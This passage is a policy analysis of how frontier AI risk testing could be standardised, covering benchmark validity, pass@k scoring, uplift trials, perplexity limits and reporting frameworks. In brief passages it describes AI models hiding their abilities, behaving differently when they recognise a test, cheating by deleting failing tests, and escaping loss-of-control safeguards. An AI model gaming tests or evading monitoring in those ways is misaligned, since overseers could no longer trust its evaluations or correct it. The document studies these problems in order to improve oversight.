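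Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a longer list of concerns about AI, including manipulation of public opinion, invasions of privacy, bias, and "loss of control", where AI agents work on their own to disempower people. Experts disagree vigorously about some of these concerns.

A company's list may also depend on what it knows how to test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It only researches other risks, such as AI that copies itself or hides its abilities, where understanding is limited or tests are inadequate. This is a sensible way to organise a testing programme but a poor way to choose intended impacts, because a harm can be important before anyone can measure it.

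Those who favour a narrow list can argue that catastrophes are the worst outcomes, and that a scheme covering everything would end up measuring whatever is easiest to count. But bias and harm to users affect people now, and those people have little say in what developers test. Neither argument is decisive, and a scheme probably shouldn't rely on a single account of how testing reduces all these harms. A developer that finds bias can retrain the model, and no attacker will respond by switching to a different one. For loss of control, the assumption that testers can elicit a model's real capabilities is much harder to defend than it is for misuse. A meta-standard could let each scheme owner choose which harms to cover but require it to publish the harms it leaves out, with reasons. Buyers and governments would then be less likely to mistake a good cyber score for a judgement of the model's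 overall safety.

### Measuring a catastrophe that did not happen

The owner of a fishing label can count fish to see whether it works. It's hard to see how the owner of a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes could show that it worked, because there may never be anything to count. Karnofsky described this difficulty in December 2024 for AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, noting that no AI systems with the feared ability existed to be studied, and that there were no cases of such attacks and no statistics from which to estimate their frequency. In contrast, nuclear regulators estimate the probability of accidents that damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators measure a medicine's effects on health indicators that they define in advance.

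Waiting for more evidence would not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year and a scheme halved it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the scheme and 95% with it, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the scheme worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 0.5% would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. Even that assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic while models keep improving.

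The owner can measure earlier steps in the chain instead. Anthropic (2026) did something like this in February, when it graded the theory of change behind its original 2023 policy. It had hoped the policy would force it to build better safeguards and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. Anthropic judged that both had happened. It had built filters to block content about chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that models crossing its thresholds would create agreement about the risks and prompt governments to act. That agreement mostly did not form, and governments moved slowly.

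Anthropic partly blames a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but that was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

Anthropic's successes were new safeguards and imitation by competitors, but it didn't estimate how much harm either prevented. It is easier to tell from intermediate results like these that a scheme is useless than that it works. A threshold that never changes a decision isn't reducing harm by triggering safeguards, but even when a threshold does change decisions, attackers may still get the same help elsewhere.

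Incidents and near misses provide evidence about the later steps. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its internal monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and extended the monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The incident showed that developers need safeguards in place before they release a model.

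Incident rates are a less reliable measure of success because they can rise when a developer monitors more and fall when it reports less. An owner would at least need to measure incidents relative to usage and keep the rules for detection and reporting fixed.

It also matters whether small incidents come before large ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that they probably will for biological and cyber misuse, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because criminals have reasons to start with modest targets. The prediction is less reassuring for a stolen model, which nobody can withdraw, or for an engineered virus, because the first incident might be catastrophic.

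In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument that its system is safe, and others look for gaps in the reasoning. This doesn't require a record of past disasters. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), such arguments often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in tests, and that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears.

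Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify assumptions like these, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the premise about warning signs, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its supposed precursor. Their standard would require a regulator to stop a good deal of frontier development, which would seriously discourage developers from adopting the standard voluntarily.

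Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its thresholds, but it concedes that one organisation's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A meta-standard could reduce these differences by requiring every argument to address the same list of assumptions. Even a convincing argument would show only that a particular model was safe. To show that the scheme reduced harm, its owner would also need to argue that the model, or the world, would have been less safe without it.

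Karnofsky is more willing to proceed without proof. He thinks companies should release rough policies early and improve them, and critics should ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions. But a company can revise its policy often and still lower its ambitions. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under a code like ISEAL's, Anthropic could still have made the change, but only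 after consulting the public.

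## Choosing indicators that mean the same at every developer

After naming the harm it wants to reduce, a scheme owner has to decide what to count. For cyberattacks, it might count the share of known software flaws that a model can turn into working attacks. The ISEAL Code would let the owner decide how many attempts the model gets and who grades them. If each developer made those choices separately, the same model could look safe at one company and dangerous at another.

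### Validity, reliability and comparability

An indicator is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. The construct is the thing evaluators want to measure. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of mathematical reasoning. People often treat a model's accuracy on a maths benchmark as a measure of reasoning, but the model might have memorised some of the answers. External validity is whether test results carry over to real conditions. A model that breaks into an undefended practice network might fail against a company whose security staff are watching.

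An indicator is reliable if repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, and testers can turn off most of this randomness. Answers still vary for other reasons, such as how the company running the model groups incoming requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

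Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. A written quiz on lock mechanisms could give stable scores without showing who can pick a lock. An indicator can also be valid and reliable at each of two companies without being comparable between them. To be comparable, differences in scores have to come from the models and not from how the companies tested them.

Published benchmarks often fall short on validity. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The review counted weaknesses in method without estimating how far they distorted the scores. It covered academic papers, not developers' private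 tests, but developers draw on this literature for many of their tests.

### How one model can score 20% and 67%

Suppose a model has a 0.2 probability of solving any given task on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Developer A gives it one attempt per task and expects a score of 20%. Developer B gives it five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds (pass@5). The model fails all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so B expects a score of about 67%. If both companies add safeguards when a model scores above a danger threshold of 50%, only B adds them.

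Chance can't explain a gap of this size. With 200 tasks, A's score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so it would usually fall between 14% and 26%. B's standard error is about 3.3 points, so its score would usually fall between 61% and 74%.

The better rule depends on the threat. Someone attacking a browser can see whether the attack worked and try again if it didn't, so B's rule is closer to the attacker's experience. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which of five answers is right, so B's rule would exaggerate the danger.

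The example also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, which is unrealistic. Here are three imaginary models that all score 20% on single attempts:

| Model's chance of solving each task | One attempt | Any success in five | At least three successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every task | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 0.4 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 20% | 46% | 16% |
| 1 on a fifth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

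Developer B would put only the first model over the threshold. The single-attempt score alone isn't enough to work out what B would have found. That calculation needs results for each task. It also depends on how independent the attempts are, because five attempts add little if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The third model in the table would get the same score every time it took the same 200-task test, so its benchmark accuracy has no random error. But a different 200 tasks might have included more that it could solve, so the standard error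 for its generalised accuracy is still 2.8 points. More attempts per task wouldn't reduce this error, whereas for the first model, averaging five attempts per task would cut the error from 2.8 points to about 1.3.

NIST recommends the generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that can separate these sources of variation. NIST tried it on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Jamison adds that this works only if the analyst specifies the regression correctly.

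Even the simple formula is useful for reading system cards. Astra and Mythos 5.1 scored about two points apart on SecureBio's 322 virology questions. If each company ran the questions once and the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be nearly four points, so the gap is almost no evidence of which model knows more virology.

### What a protocol has to fix

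Two voluntary official guides now cover these choices for automated benchmarks, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. NIST released the initial public draft of its guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge. That July, NAAIMES released its own guide, which built on NIST's draft and still cited the initial version.

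NAAIMES wrote its guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The guide excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, and of AI agents, which are much of what frontier developers care about most, so it doesn't directly cover jailbreak tests, cheating rates or ExploitGym. NAAIMES still considers many of the guide's practices relevant to agents. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

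A protocol starts with the construct. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define it precisely before testing, state what they are leaving out, and measure its component skills separately. In the virology test, for example, some questions include a picture, so a model with the relevant knowledge can still fail because it processes images poorly. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST also wants evaluators to document how people will use the results. France's evaluation institute suggests asking which results would change the next step. Scheme owners could usefully ask this too, since an indicator that can't change any decision isn't worth harmonising.

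The tasks then have to represent the construct. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read the test items where they can and check that the difficulty suits the models and that the set is varied, because tasks that share a quirk can all mislead in the same direction. It also recommends keeping questions or answers private. For comparisons, everyone has to use the same version of the test, and NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that readers can trace each result to the version used.

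Elicitation is harder to standardise because a prompt given to every model might happen to suit one of them. NAAIMES therefore recommends that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to know. Using the same prompts makes sense for comparing how well two models respond to ordinary users, but to learn what each could do for a determined attacker, evaluators have to look for the prompt that works best on each. A protocol could still make this fair by allowing the same staff time and computing power for each model's search.

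Testers who try a hundred prompts on the same questions may find one that works well only on those questions. NAAIMES calls this kind of mistake one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It suggests keeping two to five items for exploration, using roughly 70–80% of the rest to tune prompts and settings, and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%. These proportions are a rule of thumb. In a test with 200 tasks, they would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score, and the standard error in the earlier example would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. An owner that wants both thorough elicitation and precise scores therefore needs many tasks.

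Tools can also change which ability a test measures. A model with internet access might find the answers online, and NAAIMES lists similar shortcuts, including deleting a failing software test and copying a solution that someone left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it and searching the records for cheating. Evaluators should also report the reasoning effort, whether the safeguards were on, and which company served the model. Providers can run the same model with different limits or at lower numerical precision, which sometimes makes it less capable. To catch this, NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This would work less well as a check on the developer, since an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match is no longer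 an independent source.

An AI grader is cheap and can apply one rubric to thousands of answers, but it makes errors, so NAAIMES wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of its judgements with those of people. In a joint test led by Singapore, members of the network put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the AI judge's reliability varied, and that the strength of the models' safeguards varied across languages and types of harm. Evaluators who share a grader would therefore still have to check it in each language before comparing safety scores across languages.

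A human baseline helps readers interpret a score, but only if every developer uses the same baseline. A model scoring 25% on the virology questions would beat Anthropic's baseline, the average expert's score, but fall short of OpenAI's, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. NAAIMES calls for statistically robust baselines, and a protocol would also need to specify who the participants were, how long they had and what they could look up.

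Evaluators should report the uncertainty in their results and, where possible, calculate in advance how many tasks they need. NAAIMES also considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before starting work on the model. This makes it harder to choose a scoring rule after seeing which one gives the more convenient result.

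For most of these choices, NAAIMES asks evaluators to pick an option that suits their purpose and document it. For instance, it explains that pass@5 and the average over attempts measure different things, but doesn't specify which to use. Developers A and B could both follow the guide and still reach opposite conclusions. To make scores comparable, a meta-standard would have to require each scheme owner to set a default for every item, including the number of attempts, and require every developer to report results using those defaults. Developers could then add results from any other set-up they thought more informative.

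### Measuring how much a model helps a person

None of this shows how much a model helps its user. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines human uplift studies, which try to measure that help directly. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of participants without it. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task using internet search alone and 25% complete it using both search and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

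Uplift is closer than a test score to the harm a scheme owner worries about. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* notes that methods for comparing AI systems often fail to measure their effects on users. A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a novice little uplift, because the novice asks the wrong question or could have found the answer elsewhere.

It is also much harder to measure precisely. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of that 15-point uplift would be about 5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25. Recruiting another 100 people for laboratory work is much slower and more expensive than testing a model on another 100 questions. Anthropic has found that stronger models arrive before a long trial ends.

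NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on 24 November 2026 and invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses.) Because it is an initial draft, it doesn't yet give developers a settled method to share.

In May, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) proposed a framework for such trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They took four kinds of validity from older work on experiments and added a principle on transparency, repeatability and verification. In the usual version of the four-part scheme, researchers ask whether the statistics support the claimed effect, whether the AI caused it, whether the task represents the ability in question, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. Differences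 on any of these points could make two developers' uplift figures diverge. For example, one developer might recruit biology students and another people with no training. Participants without the model might also secretly use a different chatbot at home, which would make the uplift look too small.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run these studies and documented remedies that include standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure. These would help standardise the tasks, but the participants would still differ between studies. Developers might get more comparable results by paying for a single trial of several models, with participants randomly assigned to each model.

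The DualChem benchmark is meant to estimate uplift more cheaply. Scale AI built it in partnership with NIST's AI centre, which chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

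Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models' danger ratings for the questions differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

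Scale's research lead describes DualChem as a study of how much help a novice could get, but accuracy on its 600 questions measures the model. It would take a trial with novices to show whether a model that scores 67% helps them more than one that scores 50%, or more than a textbook does. The refusal results are also hard to turn into a safety score, because a model that answers nearly every ambiguous chemistry question helps students as well as would-be poisoners, and two developers could reasonably want different refusal rates. DualChem is better suited to comparing how models handle the same ambiguous requests, which is useful, especially as Scale has kept the questions out of circulation.

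### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from late 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and it doesn't depend on any particular task.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the whole text. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

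OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a perplexity score of about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they meet a specific safety goal, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. In a separate statement, OpenAI says that it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that the conditions for passing the first limit should concern how well people can monitor the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

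Perplexity might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It has also remained informative at OpenAI since GPT-2, whereas ordinary benchmarks become useless as models improve.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. No one knows the lowest possible score, since text is never fully predictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will reflect larger gains in ability. Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For example, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity.

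This last weakness is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as equals, though nobody would call them equally dangerous. It would also give developers a reason to seek further gains in the later stages of training, where the limit wouldn't apply. Mowshowitz also questions how much the improvement in perplexity had to do with the leap in mathematics, since many things were improving at the same time. Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

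Scores per token are also hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, a byte being roughly one character of English. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, where lower is better. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens, each harder to guess, and scores 1.0. Both totals are 200, but the first model looks better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason.

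Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the text is OpenAI's internal code, so a company that writes and trains on similar code would have an advantage, and the score may be a poor measure of how well a model understands biology. Sharing the text more widely would also let less scrupulous developers train on it.

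A neutral body could keep a more varied text secret and run every model on it. NIST does something similar for other kinds of test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme, announced in July 2026, in which developers submit models to be tested on hidden data and scored by a common method. The scheme began with models that handle images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

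Even without such a body, perplexity could be useful within one company. Mowshowitz thinks the change from one model to the next in the same family matters most at first, and measuring that doesn't require anyone else's data. A developer could be required to run a wider set of tests before going further if perplexity fell sharply. Perplexity would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, because a model can become more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same.

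### When every developer shares a blind spot

Shared indicators make it harder for a developer to choose the test on which its model looks safest. They also mean that anything the test fails to detect is missed at every company.

If three developers with similar models all use the same test, and it has a 20% chance of missing a particular dangerous ability, there is a 20% chance that all three developers miss it. If they use three different tests, each with a 20% chance of missing the ability and with unrelated failures, the chance falls to 0.2^3, or 0.8%. The real benefit would be smaller, since evaluators read the same research and often use the same software. It also depends on the developer that finds the problem telling the others.

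Automation makes a shared blind spot more likely. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. A common benchmark is especially prone to this because it has to be cheap enough for everyone to run. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and NAAIMES notes that a model might do so without mentioning it. If every developer used the same familiar test, a model that recognised it could mislead all of them at once.

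Astra's record suggests that a common test can leave out a lot. The decisive evidence for its Critical rating came from open-ended attacks, not from the benchmarks that OpenAI shares with Anthropic. Irregular's different findings on hardened targets were also useful, because they showed that the result depended on who was testing and how. If both teams had run only ExploitBench, they would probably have agreed and learned less.

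But open-ended tests like these are almost impossible to compare across companies, and a developer that relied on them entirely could explain away any unwelcome result. It seems best to require a small common set of tests with a strict protocol, and to require each developer to look for dangers outside it. The ISEAL Code already requires scheme owners to identify emerging risks. An AI code could add that a good score on the common set never excuses a developer from its own search, and that any serious danger the search finds counts towards the risk rating even if no other company has run the same test.

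## Collecting and publishing evaluation data

When one developer finds a danger that the common tests don't cover, the discovery helps others only if they hear about it. Shared tests have a milder version of this problem, because readers of a system card see a percentage but not the model's answers used to calculate it.

### From a log to a headline score

Astra's score of 55.8% on SecureBio's virology questions was calculated from a log of the test. A complete log contains every question, the model's answer, any reasoning it wrote before answering, and the mark, along with settings such as the model version and whether safeguards were on.

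More than one party has a claim on a log like this. SecureBio wrote the questions and has reason to keep them private, while OpenAI controls the model and may not want rivals to study its reasoning. ISEAL's switch from "data ownership" to "data rights" suits this situation because, in practice, the parties need to settle who may read, copy and publish each part, which they can do by contract. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, but decided which non-public facts METR could publish.

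Averaging the marks for individual questions loses information. OpenAI preserved some of it for Astra by publishing a second figure, 63.1%, which counts refusals as correct. If the lower figure counts them as wrong, Astra refused 7.3% of the questions, or about 24 of the 322. Leaving those questions out would give 55.8 / 92.7, or about 60%. SecureBio, which did leave them out, got 57.8% for a pre-release version, a difference of only about two points that could be due to the change of version, the set-up or chance. A reader with just one of OpenAI's figures couldn't have worked this out. But even with both, a reader can't tell which questions Astra refused, and if they were the most dangerous ones, neither score is a good measure of the knowledge that matters most.

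Someone then has to choose which finding to put first. After a trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI, METR (2025) considered playing down the slowdown because it suspected the result wouldn't hold for other kinds of work or for later models. It had more confidence in another finding, that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also recognised the risk that if the people choosing the message are wrong about AI, they will pass their mistake on to everyone else.

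### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about each of its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. One of their worries was that a developer might publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which would make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

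- **Threat:** which ability the test measures, who might misuse it and how, what score would show that the ability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test and marking:** the number of questions, their format, how the writers made and checked the marking criteria, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation techniques.
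- **Results:** an average or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how they took the test and how they scored, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

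A report earns half a point on each criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for more complete reporting. The information has to be in the developer's own report. If SecureBio's paper gives the experts' scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote an example of a good answer for each criterion. In one, a company has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to further tests.

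STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. An extended version would have made OpenAI and Anthropic explain their scoring on ExploitBench in the same places, but each could have kept its own scoring rule.

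### The OECD form and machine-readable labels

AI developers can report on how they apply the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct using the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It has 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. For example, the OECD asks how a company tests whether a system is fit to leave development, how the results affect its risk management, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

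Companies fill in the form almost entirely in free text. Only one question, on whether they use incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no box. A company could mention a virology score in an answer, but the form has no field for the score, the model version or the number of attempts.

One aim of the OECD form is to make companies' measures against risk comparable, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The form can probably do this for simple practices, such as whether a company publishes its test results. But a developer could fill in much of it with vague answers, like those in the ITU's example of a car buyer who asks about top speed and fuel use and is told only that the car is very fast and very cheap to run.

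Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a machine-readable file called an AI nutrition label. A program could check these files for missing entries and use them to compare thousands of systems. The proposal concentrates on bias, energy use and the origins of training data rather than on dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people. It would also report the energy the system uses on a specified task and hardware, the energy used in the final training run, and a summary of where the training data came from.

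| | STREAM | OECD form | AI nutrition label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One test of one model | A company's practices | One AI system |
| Format | Written report, with a three-page template | Online form, mostly free text | Structured file, such as JSON |
| Results | Score, uncertainty, number of runs | No separate field | Fairness measures, energy use |
| Test conditions | Model version, safeguards, elicitation | No separate field | Task, hardware and method for energy; choice of measure for fairness |

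Developers can use the same structured file and still report results that aren't comparable. Wasi and colleagues would let developers choose between measures of fairness, so one company might report whether its system makes errors equally often for men and women, and another whether it approves them at equal rates. The proposal is stricter about energy, requiring developers to specify the task, hardware and method.

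The two approaches would work well together. STREAM's criteria could become fields in a file, with separate entries for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Wasi and colleagues expect their labels to spread as software bills of materials did. These lists of a program's components became a practical requirement after a US executive order and later government purchasing rules. Evaluation files could spread the same way if governments refused to buy models without them.

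### How three developers' reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

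OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risks. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. When each criterion is scored on its best example from the three reports, 16 of the 23 are at least partly met and eight are fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reporting a good deal by copying one another. No report even partly met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and saying what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

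Three reports is a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them from companies that were already among the most open. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but two of them scored most tests independently before the group settled disagreements, and the researchers invited the companies to object. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores describe how they reported in spring 2025, not how they responded to the standard.

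Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of the virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them under its recommended all-or-nothing rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI couldn't have told readers it was departing from it, but a note that the format might be too easy would have helped.

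Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison was also imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

### Reasons for keeping data private

McCaslin and colleagues don't want developers to publish details that could help an attacker, but they show how much a careful redaction can leave in. Their sample question on modifying a pathogen hides the organism, the trait and the laboratory steps. A reader can still see that the model has to plan a long protocol, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

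Published questions may also end up in training data. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can release a single example and keep most of the benefit of a private test. An evaluator could go further and publish the result for every question, identified by number without the text, since future models would learn almost nothing from such a list.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a valuable method or avoiding embarrassment. STREAM doesn't require companies to reveal proprietary methods. This exception may matter most for elicitation, which none of the three reports fully described, because the same techniques could also improve a product.

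### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 so it could study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and it held about 15 interviews with staff. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

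Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account that it submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

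The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The most important scores are therefore those for models that outsiders can't test.

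Readers have even less evidence about what caused the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considers very weak evidence. METR also saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR's view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, so readers, who have seen much less, have reason to be even less certain.

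It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks has sped up, because both the published index and an outside group with unusual access support this. The public evidence isn't enough to establish why it sped up or how long this will last. The assessment also doesn't show whether Anthropic is speeding up more than OpenAI, because METR didn't measure OpenAI in the same way. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

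Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, since faster rivals would add to the danger that METR was studying, but it is more convincing as a reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up than to withhold its size.

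### Tiers of access and outside statements

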